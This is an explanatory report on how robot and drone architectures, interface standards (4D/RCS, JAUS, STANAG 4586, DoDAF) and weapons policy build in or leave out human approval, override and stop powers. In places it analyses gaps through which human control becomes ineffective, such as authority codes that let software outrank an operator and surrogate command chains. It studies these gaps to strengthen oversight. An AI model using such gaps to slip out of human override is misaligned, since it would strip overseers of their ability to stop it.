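# How reference architectures and standards build assumptions about human oversight into autonomous systems

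## What is a reference architecture, and how can a standard contain an assumption about people?

A reference architecture is a reusable description of the parts that a class of systems should have, what each part does and how the parts connect. Engineers have written them for unmanned vehicles, office software and, more recently, software agents driven by large language models. A standard is a related kind of document that sets agreed rules for products from different makers. These documents can determine much of an autonomous system's design before anyone builds it, including what a person does while it runs. That person might approve each action, watch and step in when something goes wrong, or have no role at all. Human oversight means a person's ability to approve, monitor, override, stop or review what an automated system does.

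An oversight assumption is whatever a reference architecture or standard requires, permits, takes for granted or leaves out about the person in charge. It can be easy to miss. Suppose a company follows a published specification to build a robot that delivers groceries along pavements, and a remote operator can see through its cameras. Most of the specification covers motors, maps and radio links. The operator's role may appear only in one clause about crossing the road, or as a single number in a safety table.

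### Architectures, interfaces and conformance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published one of the more careful sets of definitions in *4D/RCS*, its architecture for military unmanned vehicles (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002). *4D/RCS* defines an architecture as the structure that identifies and organises components, their relationships and the principles of design. An architecture also assigns functions to subsystems and specifies the interfaces between them. A "reference model architecture" must also define and model everything involved in interactions between and within subsystems, down to the units of information exchanged. By that definition, the model must include whatever passes between the grocery robot's operator and its navigation software.

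The current international definition is looser. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software, systems and enterprise — Architecture description* (2022) defines architecture as the "fundamental concepts or properties of an entity in its environment" and the principles that govern how people build and change it. The operator's office is part of the robot's environment, so the operator can belong to the architecture even if no diagram shows them.

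A reference architecture is an architecture meant to be reused. The US Department of Defense (DoD) found that the term had many meanings and very little common guidance. Its *Reference Architecture Description* (2010) defines a reference architecture as an authoritative source that "guides and constrains" many architectures and solutions in one subject area. A Department-wide reference architecture has five elements: a strategic purpose, principles, technical positions (the standards to follow), patterns and a vocabulary. DoD intends principles to last and seldom be amended, but expects technical positions to change often and patterns to change even more often. So "a person authorises every road crossing" will probably last longer as a principle than as a pattern in a diagram.

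An interface standard is narrower. It is an agreed set of messages and rules that lets parts from different makers work together. For example, a city could buy robots from one firm and operator consoles from another. The standard covers what passes between the robots and the consoles. It can define a "stop" message in full detail even if no one is at the console to send it.

Conformance means meeting a standard's requirements, shown by test, audit or declaration. NIST's *Conformity Assessment* reproduces the international definition of the assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A tester can check only specified requirements, so if a robot's specification mentions the operator only in its introduction, there is no requirement about the operator to test. A maker can issue its own statement of conformance, called a declaration, or an outside body can issue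 a certification. The definition in Gaia-X's *Attestation* adds that this assurance does not by itself amount to a legal guarantee.

The architecture description standard is an extreme case. Its conformance clause allows no tailoring, and it lists operators among its examples of stakeholders. But its requirements apply only to the description, not to the system described, so an architecture description of a robot that nobody can stop could still conform.

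### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The verb in a clause about the operator determines whether the clause is a requirement. The usual definitions for internet protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and writers of other specifications adopt them by citing the IETF's text. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MUST NOT as an absolute prohibition. SHOULD lets an implementer ignore an item for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. Bradner does not require the implementer to record those reasons or show them to anyone. MAY marks an item as optional.

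Two further rules matter for oversight. Bradner restricts MUST to cases where interoperation needs it, or where it limits behaviour with "potential for causing harm". He rules out using it merely to impose a method on implementers. A drafter who wants to write "the robot MUST wait for the operator" therefore has to argue either that other equipment depends on the wait or that crossing without it could hurt someone. (For a robot on a road the second argument is easy. For a software agent that edits a calendar it is harder.)

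The other rule is that a product without an optional feature MUST still be prepared to work with a product that has it, though without that feature. Suppose approval before crossing is optional (a MAY). A robot without it has to work with a console that offers it, but the operator at that console will never receive an approval request from that robot.

Capitalization also affects how a requirement is read. Bradner had written only that the words "are often capitalized", so readers could not tell what a lower-case "must" meant. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that the words carry their defined force only in capitals and otherwise have their normal English meanings. It adds that a lot of normative text uses none of the keywords. "The operator must approve each crossing" therefore lacks the defined force of MUST but may still be binding, and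 a reader has to judge that from context.

International standards use a different convention, with the verbs in ordinary lower case. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, "shall" indicates a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Someone reading both kinds of document has to check which convention each one follows before interpreting its verbs.

### Approval, override, stopping and review

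A mandatory clause can still leave open what the operator does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when needed to mitigate risks. By "deliberate" they mean that an organisation has assigned and trained someone for it. A passer-by who grabs a robot before it rolls into traffic has not performed oversight in this sense.

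Approval before an act is different in kind from supervision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls an approval requirement a "gate" and a power to veto or override a "switch". Its causal test is whether the system would produce its output if the person contributed nothing. If the operator is away, a robot that asks "may I cross?" stays on the kerb, while one that announces "crossing in five seconds unless you object" crosses. The two robots' screens might look almost identical, and a familiar scale of automation levels puts them on neighbouring steps (5 and 6), as if the second were only slightly more automated than the first.

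Supervision with override requires someone who is watching and can act in time. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers the process and cost of transferring control as a separate topic.

An emergency stop is a cruder switch because it ends what the system is doing without substituting a better action. The EU's AI Act gives this power to people who oversee high-risk systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the provision means that a stop button or similar mechanism should halt the system "in a safe state". Stopping halfway across a road would be dangerous for the grocery robot, so its specification needs to define a safe state, perhaps as "continue to the nearer kerb and then stop".

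Reviewing an act afterwards cannot change it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. That feedback can improve later answers, but the students have already read the earlier ones. If a reviewer checks a batch of decisions a day later but before anyone releases them, Baum and Laux count this as real-time oversight with a delay, because the reviewer can still prevent each decision. They also recognise oversight in advance, where a person sets limits before the system runs, such as barring the robot from roads with fast traffic.

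One machine can combine all of these for different functions, so the phrase "human oversight" is imprecise on its own. A draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), uses it to mean "human control and monitoring of AI systems", which is broad enough to cover most of the forms above. If the robot's specification required only "human oversight", a builder could plausibly claim to comply by having someone read the crossing logs once a week.

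### One clause, written four ways

A drafter can require the operator, permit one, assume one or omit one. The table shows the same road crossing under each treatment.

| Treatment | Clause in the robot's specification | What the builder is free to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Require | "The robot MUST NOT enter the road until it receives the operator's approval." | Nothing of the approval step. Training, screen design and the number of robots per operator remain open. |
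| Permit | "The robot MAY request the operator's approval before it enters the road." | The whole approval step. |
| Assume | "Where the robot cannot judge the traffic, the operator resolves the situation." | In practice, the operator: the sentence describes a person and obliges nobody to employ one. |
| Omit | "The robot enters the road when its sensors show a gap of eight seconds." | Everything about the operator. The builder can add one, but in a private format that other makers' consoles won't understand. |

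A SHOULD falls between the first two rows. The builder can leave the approval step out, but only after weighing the consequences.

The required version guarantees only that a gate exists, so an operator who handles forty robots and clicks "yes" every few seconds satisfies it. Baum and Laux argue more generally that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient, since the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

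The assumed version is probably the most troublesome of the four. Unlike omission, it can mislead readers about whether a person is there. A city official will picture an attentive operator, but the text doesn't require the builder to provide one. If the company does employ someone, that person may be blamed for accidents that a slow video link kept them from preventing. Gaube and colleagues warn of this "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

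### Where the assumption sits

An assumption about people is easiest to see when it appears as a component. A robot's architecture may include a box labelled "operator station", with lines to the parts it can command. In 4D/RCS, each functional element in a control node "may have an operator interface", through which a person can enter commands, override behaviour or switch to remote driving. This wording seems to permit the interface without requiring it, although "may" could also just mean that some elements have one.

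An assumption is easier to overlook when it lies in the messages a standard defines. If the interface standard for robots and consoles defines "stop" and "new destination" but no "request approval", a builder who wants an approval step has to invent the message, and it will work only with that builder's own console. The standard still allows approval, but makes it harder for anyone who mixes equipment from different builders. A standard can also have the opposite gap, requiring every robot to obey "stop" without specifying who sends it.

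In a safety calculation, the operator can turn into a number. Suppose the target is at most one collision per million crossings, and the safety analysis credits the operator with catching 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes. The collision rate is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the operator misses, so the software may make one dangerous mistake in 10,000 crossings:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

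Without the operator, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times the target. If the operator is busy and catches only 80 of every 100 mistakes, the rate is one in 50,000, twenty times the target. The multiplication is also valid only if the operator's misses are independent of the software's mistakes, which is doubtful here because both rely on the same cameras, and rain on the lens could obscure the road for both.

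The number affects how carefully engineers check the software. An assurance level is a grade that sets how much analysis and testing a function needs before it is accepted as safe, and a function with a credited human backup may get a lower grade. The four treatments also work differently in a calculation than elsewhere. A drafter can require the operator by granting the credit only for measured response times, or permit one by letting the builder choose whether to claim it. A drafter who omits the operator allows no credit, which is the most demanding option for the builder because the software then has to reach one in a million by itself.

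The last place an assumption about people can appear is in a definition of levels. For example, a scale might define a "Level 2" robot as one that crosses roads by itself while an operator stands ready to take over. This definition assumes an operator but doesn't by itself require anyone to provide one. Unless another clause makes a ready operator a condition of using the label, a company can advertise a robot as "Level 2" with no evidence of an operator beyond the label itself. A drafter could add that condition, make the operator optional at that level, or define the level only by what the machine can do.

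### Who writes these documents, and what makes them bind

Several kinds of organisation write these documents. NIST is a government agency, and SAE International is an engineers' association whose standards cover cars and aircraft. NATO members use standardisation agreements to align their national specifications, as IEEE's *Military standards* explains. ISO and IEC work through committees in which national standards bodies take part. Volunteers write IEEE's standards, and IEEE states that it does not independently test or verify the information in them. So if a committee puts an optimistic operator response time into a standard, IEEE itself won't check it. Open-source foundations, which host shared software projects, often publish a protocol with working code.

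Most of these documents are voluntary until something else makes them binding, most directly a contract. DoD's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* (2012), the US military's system safety standard, contains optional tasks that a buyer can specify. If a contract cites the standard and names no task, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory. Similarly, a city that buys grocery robots "in accordance with" a specification could receive robots that meet the mandatory clauses but have none of the optional operator features. Large organisations can also bind themselves by internal policy. DoD (2010), for example, expects its components to conform to its architecture framework "to the maximum extent possible".

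A legislature can also write a requirement for human oversight into law, or leave the detail to a standard. In the EU, a product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding law. The German engineering association VDE describes a standard covering human oversight that is planned as a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

Market adoption can make an optional feature necessary without any authority requiring it. Under Bradner's definition of MAY, a vendor may include an optional item because "a particular marketplace requires it". If the big grocery chains buy only robots that can ask for approval, every builder will implement that option, whichever verb the specification uses. If no chain asks for it, a builder who pays for operators has higher costs than competitors who don't, and all of them can claim conformance.

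## Where did the first robot architectures and interface standards put the operator?

The early architectures for unmanned machines came from space and military programmes that already had human operators. Their designers had to decide where the operator would connect to the control software, and that connection point limits how much the operator can approve, override or stop.

### One control node, repeated at every level

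The NASA/NBS Standard Reference Model for Telerobot Control System Architecture (NASREM) was an influential early design. NASA and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published it in the late 1980s for a robot that would help assemble and service a space station. NASREM divides control into levels, from whole missions down to single joints, and an operator interface connects to every level. An astronaut could move a robot arm directly with a hand controller, or give a task to a higher level and leave the movements to the software.

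James Albus, one of NASREM's writers, later led the work on 4D/RCS. The name combines NIST's Real-time Control System (RCS) with a German method of machine vision that works in three dimensions plus time. The 2002 version builds a whole military force out of one repeated unit, the control node. As Albus and colleagues describe it, a node combines a knowledge database with four processes:

- Sensory processing turns signals from cameras, laser radar and other sensors into objects and events.
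- World modelling maintains a best estimate of the surroundings, predicts what the sensors should pick up next and simulates the results of possible plans.
- Value judgment scores those simulated results for cost, risk and benefit.
- Behaviour generation selects the best plan, carries it out and corrects errors along the way.

Each node takes commands from the node above it, breaks them into smaller tasks and passes those to the nodes below. Status reports and sensor information travel back up. The main example has eight levels, from a battalion of 160 or more vehicles down to the actuators that steer, brake or point a camera. The upper levels copy the army's chain of command so that human commanders will find the structure intuitive.

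This architecture has two places for a person. A person can fill a node, because either software or "a human or management unit" can do a node's work at any level. A human platoon leader who receives orders, plans and assigns subtasks therefore has the same position in the architecture as a program that does those things. A person can also work beside a node, at an operator interface, and intervene in whatever the software is doing.

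Through that interface, an operator can issue commands and overrides and drive the vehicle remotely. The operator can also put the system into single-step or pause mode, halt it, or change its speed, priorities or entire mission. Operators can view maps, camera images and internal variables, and display a plan before or while the vehicle carries it out.

Albus and colleagues list two powers that look like approval steps, verifying a target and authorising the use of weapons, among the things the interface makes possible. They don't say that a vehicle must hold fire until the authorisation arrives. A builder could therefore include both an "authorise" button and a mode in which nobody needs to press it, and still fit this description of the interface.

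Elsewhere, the same document includes a stronger claim, that the vehicles "will always obey direct orders from human commanders". This claim seems to rest on the cost functions that steer planning at every level. If so, obedience depends on designers setting the values in those functions correctly. This is a weaker safeguard than a separate stop mechanism, which would work even if the values were wrong.

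### From "contains" to "may have"

Albus (1999), in *4-D/RCS Reference Model Architecture for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, wrote that each node "also contains" a knowledge database and an operator interface. By 2002 the architecture's wording had changed to "may have", which, read literally, makes the interface optional.

The formal definition of a node in 2002 also leaves out the operator. It covers sensing, computing values, modelling the world, predicting, planning and executing tasks. The 2002 list of a node's components keeps the knowledge database but drops the operator interface, which had appeared in the same sentence as the database in 1999.

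The difference between the 1999 and 2002 sentences may not mean much. The 1999 sentence comes from an abstract, where writers simplify, and it describes the node, while the 2002 sentence describes the separate processes inside it. The architecture's purpose had also changed. Earlier versions supported experimental unmanned ground vehicles, but version 2.0 covered a mixed force in which people would fill many of the nodes, and a node made up of a human commander and staff hardly needs a panel for overriding it. The 2002 text also describes the operator's powers at length, which would be odd if it were meant to remove the operator.

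So the change probably doesn't reflect a decision to reduce oversight, but it still matters to anyone who builds from the text. Under the 1999 wording, a node without an operator interface is incomplete. The 2002 wording permits such a node, so a buyer who wants an interface at a particular level has to ask for it.

### How long does a person have to approve a plan?

Even with an interface at every level, some kinds of oversight aren't possible at some levels. 4D/RCS gives typical figures for how far ahead each level plans and how often it replaces its plan, which we can use to estimate where an approval step could work. The last column below, calculated from the replanning figures, shows how many decisions an operator would face each hour if they had to approve every new plan from one node.

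| Level | Plan looks ahead | New plan every | Approvals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo (single actuators) | 50 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 720,000 |
| Primitive (groups of actuators) | 500 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 72,000 |
| Subsystem (such as mobility) | 5 seconds | 500 milliseconds | 7,200 |
| Vehicle | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 720 |
| Section (several vehicles) | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 60 |
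| Platoon (10 or more vehicles) | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 12 |
| Company (40 or more) | 5 hours | 25 minutes | 2.4 |
| Battalion (160 or more) | 24 hours | 2 hours | 0.5 |

Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to review a plan and decide whether to approve it. At subsystem level and below, the plan expires before the operator answers. At vehicle level, the plan still has 50 seconds left, but the software has already replaced it twice, so the operator is approving an outdated plan. Each hour of driving would also require 720 decisions, which would take the operator two hours.

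Approval becomes practical from section level upwards. A section produces 60 plans an hour, and approving them takes a sixth of one operator's time, so one operator could in theory cover six sections by doing nothing else. A battalion commander has two hours for each plan and can discuss it with subordinates first.

The boundary depends on the ten-second assumption, but not by much. An operator who decides in two seconds could approve every plan for a single vehicle, at a cost of 24 minutes in each hour. The same operator would need four hours for every hour of one subsystem's plans. No plausible amount of training brings approval down to that level, and the servo level issues 200 outputs a second. (These are example figures for a notional battalion. Albus and colleagues expect designers to choose others for other kinds of machine.)

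One way to put approval into a faster system is to have the operator approve something that lasts longer than a plan, such as a command. In 4D/RCS, a new command from the platoon level typically takes about ten minutes to complete, one from the company level about an hour, and one from the battalion level about five hours. An operator can approve "move to this position" once, and the software can then revise the route as often as needed without new approval.

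The other is to make the machine wait, which works only if waiting is safe. A weapon can stay unfired while someone checks the target, and a vehicle can stop in front of a bridge, but a braking controller can't pause for ten seconds while braking. The single-step mode on the operator's list presumably allows approval even in fast loops, because the software would halt after each step. This is useful in a workshop but hardly while the vehicle is driving.

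At the lowest three levels, this means the operator can only observe after the fact, change the mode, or order a stop. Even an operator who takes over by remote control depends on the automation there, because they replace the commands from above while the servo loops underneath keep running by themselves.

### When the vehicle loses contact

All these powers require a working connection. Albus and colleagues expected vehicles to communicate with each other and with their superiors only occasionally, over a low-bandwidth and often unreliable radio channel. The operator's display would update only as fast as the channel allowed.

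The architecture gives each vehicle a "surrogate chain of command" to fall back on when it loses contact with its superiors. The vehicle carries its own copies of the section, platoon and company nodes above it, and these estimate what its superiors would have ordered. In the example, the three surrogate levels plan ten minutes, one hour and five hours ahead, so a vehicle that loses its link could in principle follow its estimate of the company commander's plan for five hours.

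The copies also let a vehicle take over the duties of a lost superior, and they provide a separate node for each higher-level task. A human commander can use them to work with the vehicle at the level that suits the task, for example by giving it a platoon-level instruction instead of steering it.

The surrogate chain is a careful answer to an engineering problem, but it is troubling for oversight. The architecture requires vehicles out of contact to respect the goals, priorities and rules of engagement that human commanders have set, which is a form of oversight in advance. But the surrogate nodes replace the commander with a prediction. None of the chain's four stated purposes is to distinguish decisions that may rest on that prediction from those that must wait until a real commander is back in contact.

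4D/RCS also allows the chain of command to change during an operation. In one example, a group of unmanned aircraft passes from a base flight controller to a route controller and then to a combat controller. Each transfer changes who is responsible for supervising the aircraft, so designers have to specify the handover. Later interface standards devoted much more space to handovers.

### Reactive robots have no plan to approve

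The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed a very different architecture in 1986. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it explore. A higher layer could suppress the signals of a lower one, but the robot had no central planner or model of the world.

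Albus and colleagues presented 4D/RCS's use of a world model in every control loop as a principal difference from such "purely reactive" designs. As developers of a competing architecture, they argued that a reactive robot doesn't combine information from several sensors over time or use prior knowledge, which limits how sophisticated its behaviour can be. Brooks thought that detailed internal models made robots slow and fragile, and that a robot could do better by checking the world directly.

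A world model helps oversight, though neither side was mainly arguing about this. When a robot plans, a person can check a route on a map, a predicted result or an identified target before the robot acts. A purely reactive robot has no plan to approve, so an operator can only watch it and override it, either by switching it off or by adding a signal that suppresses one of its layers.

4D/RCS and Brooks's designs differ less in practice than they seem to. 4D/RCS combines planning with fast reactive loops at every level, and its servo level is about as closed to human approval as anything Brooks built. But the slower levels above it produce plans that people can read.

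### JAUS: control goes to the highest authority code

4D/RCS mostly covers what happens inside the control software. The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), which began as a US defence project for ground vehicles, focuses on reusable components and the messages between them. Its stated purpose is to reduce the lifetime cost of unmanned systems. *The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems Reference Architecture Specification* (2007) covers every class of system "from remote control toward autonomous", and a vehicle can move along that range by swapping or adding components.

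Four technical constraints keep JAUS general by making it independent of the vehicle, the mission, the computer hardware and the technology. No similar constraint guarantees an operator or requires the architecture to work equally well without one. The project puts operational requirements in a separate document, the Domain Model, which describes what the buyer needs. A need for human approval would therefore start with the buyer and reach the technical specification only after an evaluation with simulations or a prototype.

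What JAUS does specify is who controls a component. OpenJAUS's *Message RequestControl* (2019) reproduces the relevant message. It has one mandatory field, a one-byte authority code, which gives 256 possible values. The exchange works like this:

1. A component that wants control sends a request with its own authority code.
2. Once it has control, the receiving component executes only its commands.
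3. The receiver ignores commands from all others, unless they come from a component with higher authority.
4. The receiver must always accept control by the component with the highest authority that requests it.

Suppose a robot's on-board planner has an authority code of 100 and the operator's console has 200. The planner is steering when the operator sees a child near the road and requests control. Because the console's code is higher, the driving component must accept the request and ignore the planner from then on. If the installer had swapped the two codes, the driving component would ignore the operator's request. Two consoles with equal codes can't take control from each other either, because the rule requires a higher code.

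The message format is the same in all these cases. JAUS allows a person to override, and this is reliable if someone has assigned the codes sensibly, but the control-request message doesn't reserve the top codes for people. A tester who checks only that the robot handles the message correctly would pass a system whether or not its codes make human override reliable.

The specification lists System Commander and Subsystem Commander, whose titles suggest a person in charge, as command and control components. Their identification numbers, 40 and 32, belong to the same scheme that gives the primitive driver number 33 and the visual sensor number 37. Components may communicate only by messages. A control request carries an authority code but no field for whether a person or a program is making it, so a receiving component cannot enforce a rule that its commander must be human. Any such rule would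 have to bind the people who build and run the system.

A builder can also bypass the commander components. They appear in the specification's architecture framework, which is separate from the message set, and developers may use the message set on its own. A robot can therefore use JAUS messages correctly even if its designers never considered who its System Commander is.

### STANAG 4586: a standard control station for different aircraft

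NATO members had bought unmanned aircraft separately, each with its own ground station, data link and message formats, so one country's operators couldn't control another's aircraft or receive its images directly. STANAG 4586, a NATO standardisation agreement, defines common interfaces for the control station. The details below come from a draft of its third edition.

The architecture has two main parts. The core control system is the common software that operators use, whatever aircraft they are flying. The vehicle specific module translates between that software's standard messages and the formats of one type of aircraft. This module can be on the ground, in the aircraft or split between them, and the aircraft's manufacturer would normally supply it. The messages between the two parts make up the data link interface. A separate set of human computer interface requirements defines what the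 station must show operators and let them do.

NATO assigns all time-critical control to the vehicle specific module and bars the core system from running real-time processes that the aircraft depends on. The draft acknowledges that this division "presumes a reasonable level of automation in the system". An operator at a standard station can send steering commands, routes and changes of mode, while software closer to the aircraft runs the fast control loops. If a person has to fly the aircraft by hand, the controls must connect directly to the module and bypass the standard interface. The draft describes this as a possible approach for older systems and for aircraft not sophisticated enough to operate autonomously. Supervision is therefore the form of control that transfers most easily between aircraft, since hand flying remains specific to each one.

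The message tables also set a maximum time between the operator's input and the message leaving the core system, which is half a second for a flight termination command, one second for a steering command and two seconds for a request to take control. The draft sets no fixed or maximum delay for exchanges between the core system and the vehicle module, and it warns that delivery of a message may be guaranteed while its timing is not. A station can therefore meet the half-second limit for flight termination even if the command reaches the aircraft late.

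The five levels of interoperability describe what one unit can do with another unit's aircraft. At Level 1 it receives sensor images indirectly, and at Level 2 it receives them directly from the aircraft. Level 3 covers control of the payload, such as a camera or weapon. Level 4 covers control of the aircraft in flight, and Level 5 covers launch and recovery. The levels are independent in this edition, so one station can control the camera at Level 3 while another flies the aircraft at Level 4. They aren't levels of autonomy, since a remotely piloted aircraft and one that plans its own route could both be at Level 4.

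### What a NATO operator must be able to do

The human computer interface appendix is short and mostly mandatory. Stations that control the aircraft must provide controls and displays for every flight mode it supports. A qualified operator must be able to upload a mission plan, and to update the current one at any time before or during flight. They must also be able to hand the aircraft to another station with a qualified operator and follow the handover's progress. Stations from Level 2 upwards must display warnings, cautions and advisories.

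The appendix adds a few clauses for weapons. The station must clearly label the release mechanism and show how many uses remain, and a safety interlock must stop the operator from releasing a payload inadvertently. The interlock clause assumes that a person starts the release, and it protects against that person's mistakes. The appendix has no matching clause for release by the aircraft's own software. Yet the draft's glossary defines "waypoint control" as a semi-autonomous or man-in-the-loop method in which points on a route trigger actions by the aircraft, its sensors or its weapons. An operator could presumably plan a weapon release this way in advance, and the interlock wouldn't apply at the moment of release.

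Almost all of these clauses apply to the station, not the organisation that staffs it. The station must *enable* a qualified operator to do things. The draft leaves the user, such as an air force, to decide who is qualified, and developers don't have to validate this in their tests, so a station could pass every test with nobody trained to use it. The draft excludes operators' proficiency, human factors and ergonomics from its scope, and is meant not to imply any particular way of running operations. NATO acknowledged that minimum standards of proficiency were "also required".

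Warnings to the operator are split in a similar way. The core system shows warnings that could apply to any aircraft. If engine number two has a problem, a light flashes, and the operator clicks on it to request details. The vehicle module then draws its own window on the operator's screen, which the core system displays but cannot interpret. This keeps the screen uncluttered and lets one station handle many aircraft, but it makes the operator the only check at the station on details specific to one aircraft.

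For autonomous flight, the draft adds messages that let an operator state goals and limits. The station sends a list of activities, each with constraints such as "after waypoint 3" or "before waypoint 9". The aircraft or its module replies with the constraints it can satisfy and the activities it will carry out. If conditions change during the mission, it must report any planned activity it will now drop and any activity it had ruled out but will now perform.

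The NATO standard requires an aircraft to send its operator that second report when it is about to take an action it had earlier reported it would not take. An approval step might have come here, but the sequence ends with the report, and none of the seven messages in the autonomy group is an approval or a refusal. The operator can still intervene with an immediate command, so this is supervision with override, and it depends on someone reading the report in time. A manufacturer could add a private approval message, but that would work against the sharing of aircraft that NATO wrote the standard to support.

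STANAG 4586 handles taking control from another operator differently from JAUS. A station can request control, hand it over or assert an override, and the request has no field for rank. A station that controls an aircraft keeps it until it gives up control, disconnects, or loses control to a second station that asserts an override when the first isn't asserting one. Whoever flies the aircraft can also reclaim a payload from whoever is operating it. STANAG 4586 leaves more to procedure than JAUS, which settles such conflicts with a number set in advance, because two commanders who both think they should be in charge can use the same override.

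The fallback for a lost link is also simpler than a surrogate chain of command. While planning the mission, the operator selects "rules of safety" for such failures, for example a pre-programmed recovery route, and the aircraft follows them automatically. A person has made the decision, but before the flight and without knowing the circumstances. This is less flexible than 4D/RCS but more predictable, since the operator can know beforehand what the aircraft will do if the link is lost.

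### Who used them?

NIST developed 4D/RCS with the Army Research Laboratory and the German Ministry of Defence for Demo III, a US Army project on experimental unmanned ground vehicles. *Intelligent Control and Tactical Behavior Development* (Albus and Barbera, 2006) reports that engineering tests in 2002 and 2003 showed that the project's autonomous mobility technology had reached Technology Readiness Level 6, which means a prototype demonstration in a relevant environment. This is good evidence that the programme's vehicles could drive themselves, but it doesn't show whether operators could supervise them well through the interfaces that the architecture describes.

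The partnership's early work gave the driver a much more direct role. In the early 1990s, NIST developed a technique in which a person drove a vehicle out by remote control and the vehicle then retraced the recorded path by itself. Ten years later, the same partners were working on tactical behaviours for ground and air vehicles.

4D/RCS also came close to being compulsory. In 2002 the Army's tank and automotive research centre, TARDEC, had included it in the draft of its vehicle electronics architecture as a mandate for robotic systems. A mandate in a draft shows that the Army took the design seriously, not that contractors had to follow it. Even a final mandate would have carried over the optional wording, so it could have required every robotic vehicle to use 4D/RCS nodes while leaving open which of them had an operator interface. (The US Air Force has since backed an architecture of its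 own for autonomous aircraft, A-GRA.)

JAUS moved from the defence world to SAE International, which now publishes it through its AS-4 committee. OpenJAUS reprints the control-request message with SAE's permission and directs developers to buy the standard itself. The move to SAE made the authority-code rule available to any company that builds unmanned systems, including those with no military chain of command to decide who gets the higher authority code.

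The draft of STANAG 4586 contains some evidence of interest in the standard. It assigns identification numbers to two control stations, the US Army's One System and the US Navy's TCS, and to 67 types of aircraft, including the Predator, the Global Hawk and the British Watchkeeper. Stations and aircraft use these numbers to identify themselves in messages, but the numbers don't show that any of these systems met the standard. NATO members could also agree to implement it "in whole or in part". A country that adopted only Levels 1 and 2 would share images with its allies without taking on any of the clauses about controlling an aircraft or its weapons.

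## Do defence architecture frameworks and weapons policy require human control?

JAUS and STANAG 4586 define messages that an operator can send, but leave each armed force to decide whether anyone has to send them. An armed force could set that requirement in the framework its engineers use to describe systems, or in its weapons policy. In the United States, neither requires a person to approve each use of force. The framework has no rule about human control, and the policy requires "appropriate" human judgment without specifying how much.

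### A "performer" can be a person or a program

The DoD Architecture Framework (DoDAF) sets a common format for describing defence systems. It lists the kinds of tables and diagrams a project can use to describe a system such as a drone, whatever parts that system has. Version 2 groups these into eight viewpoints, including operations, systems, services and standards. One kind shows the activities in a mission, another shows which equipment exchanges data, and another traces the order of events.

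DoDAF calls whatever carries out an activity a "performer", which can be a person, an automated system or any combination of these. Suppose two firms describe the same armed drone, and one assigns the activity "authorise weapon release" to the mission commander while the other assigns it to a targeting program. Both descriptions can conform to DoDAF, because conformance depends on whether the data follow its vocabulary and can move between software tools.

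The format makes the firms' choices easy to compare if both draw the relevant diagram. But DoDAF lets each project pick the models that suit its purpose, so a firm could leave out the ones that show who authorises a release.

This neutrality is useful early in a project, when planners know that the target must be identified but haven't decided whether a crew member or a program will do it. But it also means that a person appears in much the same way as a machine, as a box that receives and sends information. The box doesn't show whether the commander is trained, tired or busy with five other drones.

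### Human views and the personnel domain

*Architecture Framework Human View* (Handley and Smillie, 2008) describes a NATO panel's proposal to fill this gap with an extra viewpoint about people. The viewpoint's eight parts cover the overall concept, constraints such as staffing and health hazards, tasks, roles, the network of people who work together, training, performance measures, and "human dynamics", or how all of these change during an operation. The part on tasks includes how work is divided between people and machines.

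Dynamics matter because an ordinary connection diagram would show a valid link to the operator whether or not the operator has time to respond. Suppose each drone asks its operator for a decision every two minutes, and each decision takes 30 seconds. An operator with one drone is busy for a quarter of the time. An operator with six drones faces three minutes of decisions every two minutes, so requests pile up or the operator stops reading them.

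British researchers wrote a handbook of seven human views for MODAF, the Ministry of Defence's framework. These views cover similar topics to NATO's, with more emphasis on whether enough qualified personnel will be available. Both proposals document human work without requiring any particular amount of it. Neither became one of the eight viewpoints in DoDAF version 2.

The Unified Architecture Framework (UAF), which the Object Management Group developed to combine the American, British and NATO frameworks, includes a personnel domain with views for posts, organisations, competences and performance. It also defines a "control" link, with a tank driver as the example. An architect can use these to record that someone with a named post and specified training controls an aircraft. But the architect can also leave the personnel views empty, or draw the same link from one machine to another.

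### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Department of Defense announced a revision in January 2023 in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The directive's stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 text covers causes such as human error, degraded communications, coding errors and cyberattacks.

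The central requirement is that the weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise this judgment well before the weapon fires, for example when deciding to launch it into a particular area. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for UN talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon.

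Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noticed that the 2023 text replaced "shall" with "will", which could turn an obligation into a prediction. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the Department's style guide. That is plausible, and the review process would make little sense if its requirements were predictions. But readers again have to know the house style to tell whether a verb states a requirement.

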